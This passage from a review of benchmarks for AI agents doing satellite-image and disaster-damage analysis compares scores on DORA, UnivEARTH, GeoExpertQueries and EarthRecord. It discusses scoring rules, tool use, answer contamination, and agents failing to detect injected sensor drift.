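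A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 20% of the reference, a point if it is within 20 pixels, and an outline if its IoU is at least 0.5. These rules are convenient but don't reflect how serious an error would be in practice. One question asks how many intact hospitals are within 800 m of the site of the Beirut explosion. The answer is 5, so 4 and 6 also count as correct, although sending patients to a hospital that isn't there is a serious mistake. An error of 20 pixels is 30 cm on the ground in the sharpest images and 200 m in the coarsest.

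The table shows average scores. The expert sequence is the series of tool calls that the task's author planned, run with the same detection programs the agents use.

| | All tasks | Damage assessment | Planning | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert sequence | 80.5% | 71.3% | 83.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with tools | 53.7% | 54.2% | 59.8% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools | 52.0% | 54.4% | 51.8% | 45.5% |
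| GPT-5.4 with tools | 47.6% | 52.9% | 53.5% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without tools | 18.6% | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% |

Gemini had the best overall score of the 13 models. Like the other agents, it mostly made errors in connecting the steps. In 38.5% of errors, the agent gave a tool the wrong map from an earlier step. Another 14.3% came from using outdated class numbers. For example, a tool may convert a map with damage levels 1, 2 and 3 to black and white, so a later search for level 3 finds nothing.

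Telling three of the models which tools to use, and in what order, raised their scores by only 1.1 to 4.4 points, though the models still had to supply the right files and settings. Short benchmark questions can't reveal how much agents weaken on longer tasks. The best agents came within 7 points of the expert sequence on tasks that needed two or three steps, but fell 56 points behind on tasks that needed 11 or more.

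### What tools change

An agent can earn full marks for counting the cars in a car park without recognising any itself, by sending the image to a detection program and repeating the number it returns. Gemini's 48-point gain on damage assessment in DORA is therefore mostly evidence about the detection programs and the agent's ability to use them. An agent can also choose the right images and method but score zero because it mistyped a file name.

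Two earlier benchmarks test this kind of tool use on a wider range of work. *ThinkGeo* (2025) has 486 tasks, 436 with optical images and 50 with radar, on subjects including urban planning, disaster assessment, traffic and airports. Experts checked the 1,778 steps in its reference solutions. *Bridging Perception and Action* (2026) used only 387 of these tasks, chosen because the tools behaved predictably on them. If a tool's results vary between runs, an agent can make the same decisions and get a different score.

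The other benchmark is Earth-Bench, from *Earth-Agent* (2025). It has 248 tasks, 104 tools and three kinds of data: ordinary colour images, raw spectral measurements and finished products such as temperature maps. Its 13,729 images average about 55 per task, so agents need to process series of images, not just describe one. *Earth-Agent* scores both the agent's steps and its final answer, and reports that even the best models of 2025 had limited success.

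Scoring each step helps locate a failure, but it can penalise an agent for solving the task in a different, equally good way. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the final answer as the main score in DORA. *IC-EO* (Lahouel, Lopata and colleagues, 2026) separates the possible causes of failure differently, by testing how accurate the tools are, whether the agent writes valid code and whether it completes the task. A user can then tell whether to replace the detection program or the language model.

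Ready-made tools also make a test easier than the practical work it represents. *OpenEarth-Agent* (2026) points out that the tools in Earth-Bench closely fit the benchmark's own data. An analyst with images from an unfamiliar sensor may have no tools suited to them.

In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), agents must operate QGIS, a widely used mapping program, through its graphical interface. The six tasks include tracing buildings, aligning a radar image with an optical one and grading building damage. Eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tried each task once, and 13 of the 66 attempts succeeded. Of the 53 failures, 28 ended in an incorrect result. The other 25 were void or stopped early, so they provide little evidence of whether the models can recognise damage.

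### Answering questions from satellite archives

UnivEARTH tests whether a model can find the data as well as analyse it. In *Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) based the benchmark's 140 yes/no questions on articles from NASA's Earth Observatory website. One question is whether a river basin in California had more snow on 1 April 2017 than on the same date in 2015. The model must choose among more than 400 image collections in Google Earth Engine, then write code that extracts the answer.

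The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 33.0%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. But 59.8% of its programs produced no answer, and the rest were right 81.3% of the time. The 33.0% therefore mainly measures whether the code produced an answer. Models often got the name of an image collection wrong, and those that did so more often had lower accuracy.

Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later expanded the benchmark to 408 questions. Models averaged up to 40.0% on their first attempt. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could see their errors and try again, they reached about 60%.

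The original 140 questions are no longer a useful test. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with different amounts of help and didn't require it to write code. They also used CBGB, a set of 44 questions with numerical answers, and GeoExpertQueries, their own set of 76 open-ended problems based on practitioners' work.

| Gemini 3.8 Flash | UnivEARTH | CBGB | GeoExpertQueries |
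|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 93.6 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Web search, maps and offline code | 98.3 | 19.7 | 3.3 |
| Google's geospatial tools | 98.8 | 87.9 | 52.2 |
| The same tools and a planning stage | 98.1 | 86.4 | 62.7 |

The model answered almost all of the UnivEARTH questions without satellite data. The NASA articles behind the questions state the findings, so the answers could come from its training data or a web search. With the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full agent scored 89.5%, while the same model with web search scored 96.7%. The full agent attempted the satellite analysis more often, and some of those attempts failed. A user who chose by UnivEARTH score would pick the model with web search, which skips the satellite analysis and so would be little use for a flood that happened yesterday.

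CBGB still requires the data, but its answers can go out of date. Slonim and colleagues had to correct four of the 44 answers because the satellite images had been reprocessed or, in one case, the boundary of a protected area had moved.

GeoExpertQueries is closer to an analyst's work. One problem is to estimate structural damage from the 2022 floods in Pakistan and combine the estimate with poverty maps to decide who should get reconstruction grants first. Three experts independently wrote a method for each problem, and a model judge compares the agent's steps with a merged version of the three methods. For four problems, the experts' methods were incompatible. On a question about water quality, two experts relied on satellite images and the third wanted only local measurements.

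A score of 62.7 means the agent did much of what the experts would have done, not that its answers were right. The judge agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other, which was only moderately. Google built both the agent and the test. Slonim and colleagues describe the agent's output as a first draft for experts to review, which is a fair reading of the result.

Every system was also told to make its best effort, so that it wouldn't lose points by declining. Without that instruction, Google's agent declines when it lacks the data. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent declines when it should, which matters a great deal to someone deciding where to send a rescue team.

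### Is it the ground that changed?

The agents in *EarthRecord*, the test with four decades of satellite data, start from raw files. They have to remove clouds and reconcile different sensors themselves, and some of the Landsat images are up to 15.7 km out of place. The six best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, correctly answered 92.0% of the questions whose answers they could compute directly from the data, such as whether an area had become greener. When they first had to map a change from the images, such as the loss of a forest, they answered only 61.1% correctly.

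Viewing images made little difference to how well the three best models answered questions about what was on the ground. They gave almost the same answers without an image viewer, when they could still analyse the pixel values with code or rely on what they knew about the region. Without any satellite data, Opus 5.5 got 66% of these questions right, compared with 81% with the data.

Some answers were marked wrong because of reasonable choices. One question asks whether winters after 2013 had fewer snow days. All 13 attempts that counted from October to April or longer found a decrease, matching the reference answer, but none of the 10 that counted only December to February did. An analyst would state which months were counted and perhaps report both results, but the benchmark marks the December-to-February answers wrong.

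In one experiment, researchers altered the data from one satellite and left the rest unchanged. In most cases, they scaled its values by up to 20% from 2018 onwards, as if the instrument had drifted. The agents then gave wrong answers to 53.5% of the questions they had answered correctly with the original data. Randomly removing a few images, as a control, changed only 12% of the right answers. The agents could have found the fault by comparing satellites, but they blamed the instrument in only 3.5% of the attempts that went wrong. Agents that noticed a break more often explained it as a real event, such as drought or clearing.

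The researchers chose alterations that would change the conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. But it does show that a model can score over 80% on the ordinary questions without making a check that a careful analyst would make.

### Detection programs and trained analysts

On damage assessment in DORA, the expert sequence that used dedicated detection programs scored 71.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 6.0% from the images alone. The comparison is rough, and much of the gap may have little to do with vision, because the model had no software for measuring areas and lacked the maps that some questions required. The detection programs had also been trained on other images from the same datasets, so they would probably do worse after an unfamiliar kind of disaster.

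In a fairer comparison by Gupta and colleagues, their dedicated system SIREN counted disaster damage more accurately than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the same images. For repeated counts of the same kind of damage, a dedicated system is still the safer choice.

Developers of practical systems also seem cautious. *HASTE* (2026), a platform for mapping building damage soon after a disaster, describes its use of vision-language models as early work. Without special training, one of its experimental tools was 93% accurate at telling buildings from background, but that task is much easier than telling damaged buildings from intact ones.

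No published study seems to have compared current models with trained damage analysts on the same images, and no evaluation described here tests whether models that rank higher on a benchmark do better in the field. Testing either would require inspections on the ground, because analysts and models can both miss a ground floor that has collapsed under an intact roof. It would also require more than a few models, because with only three, a benchmark unrelated to field performance would still match the field ranking by chance one time in six.
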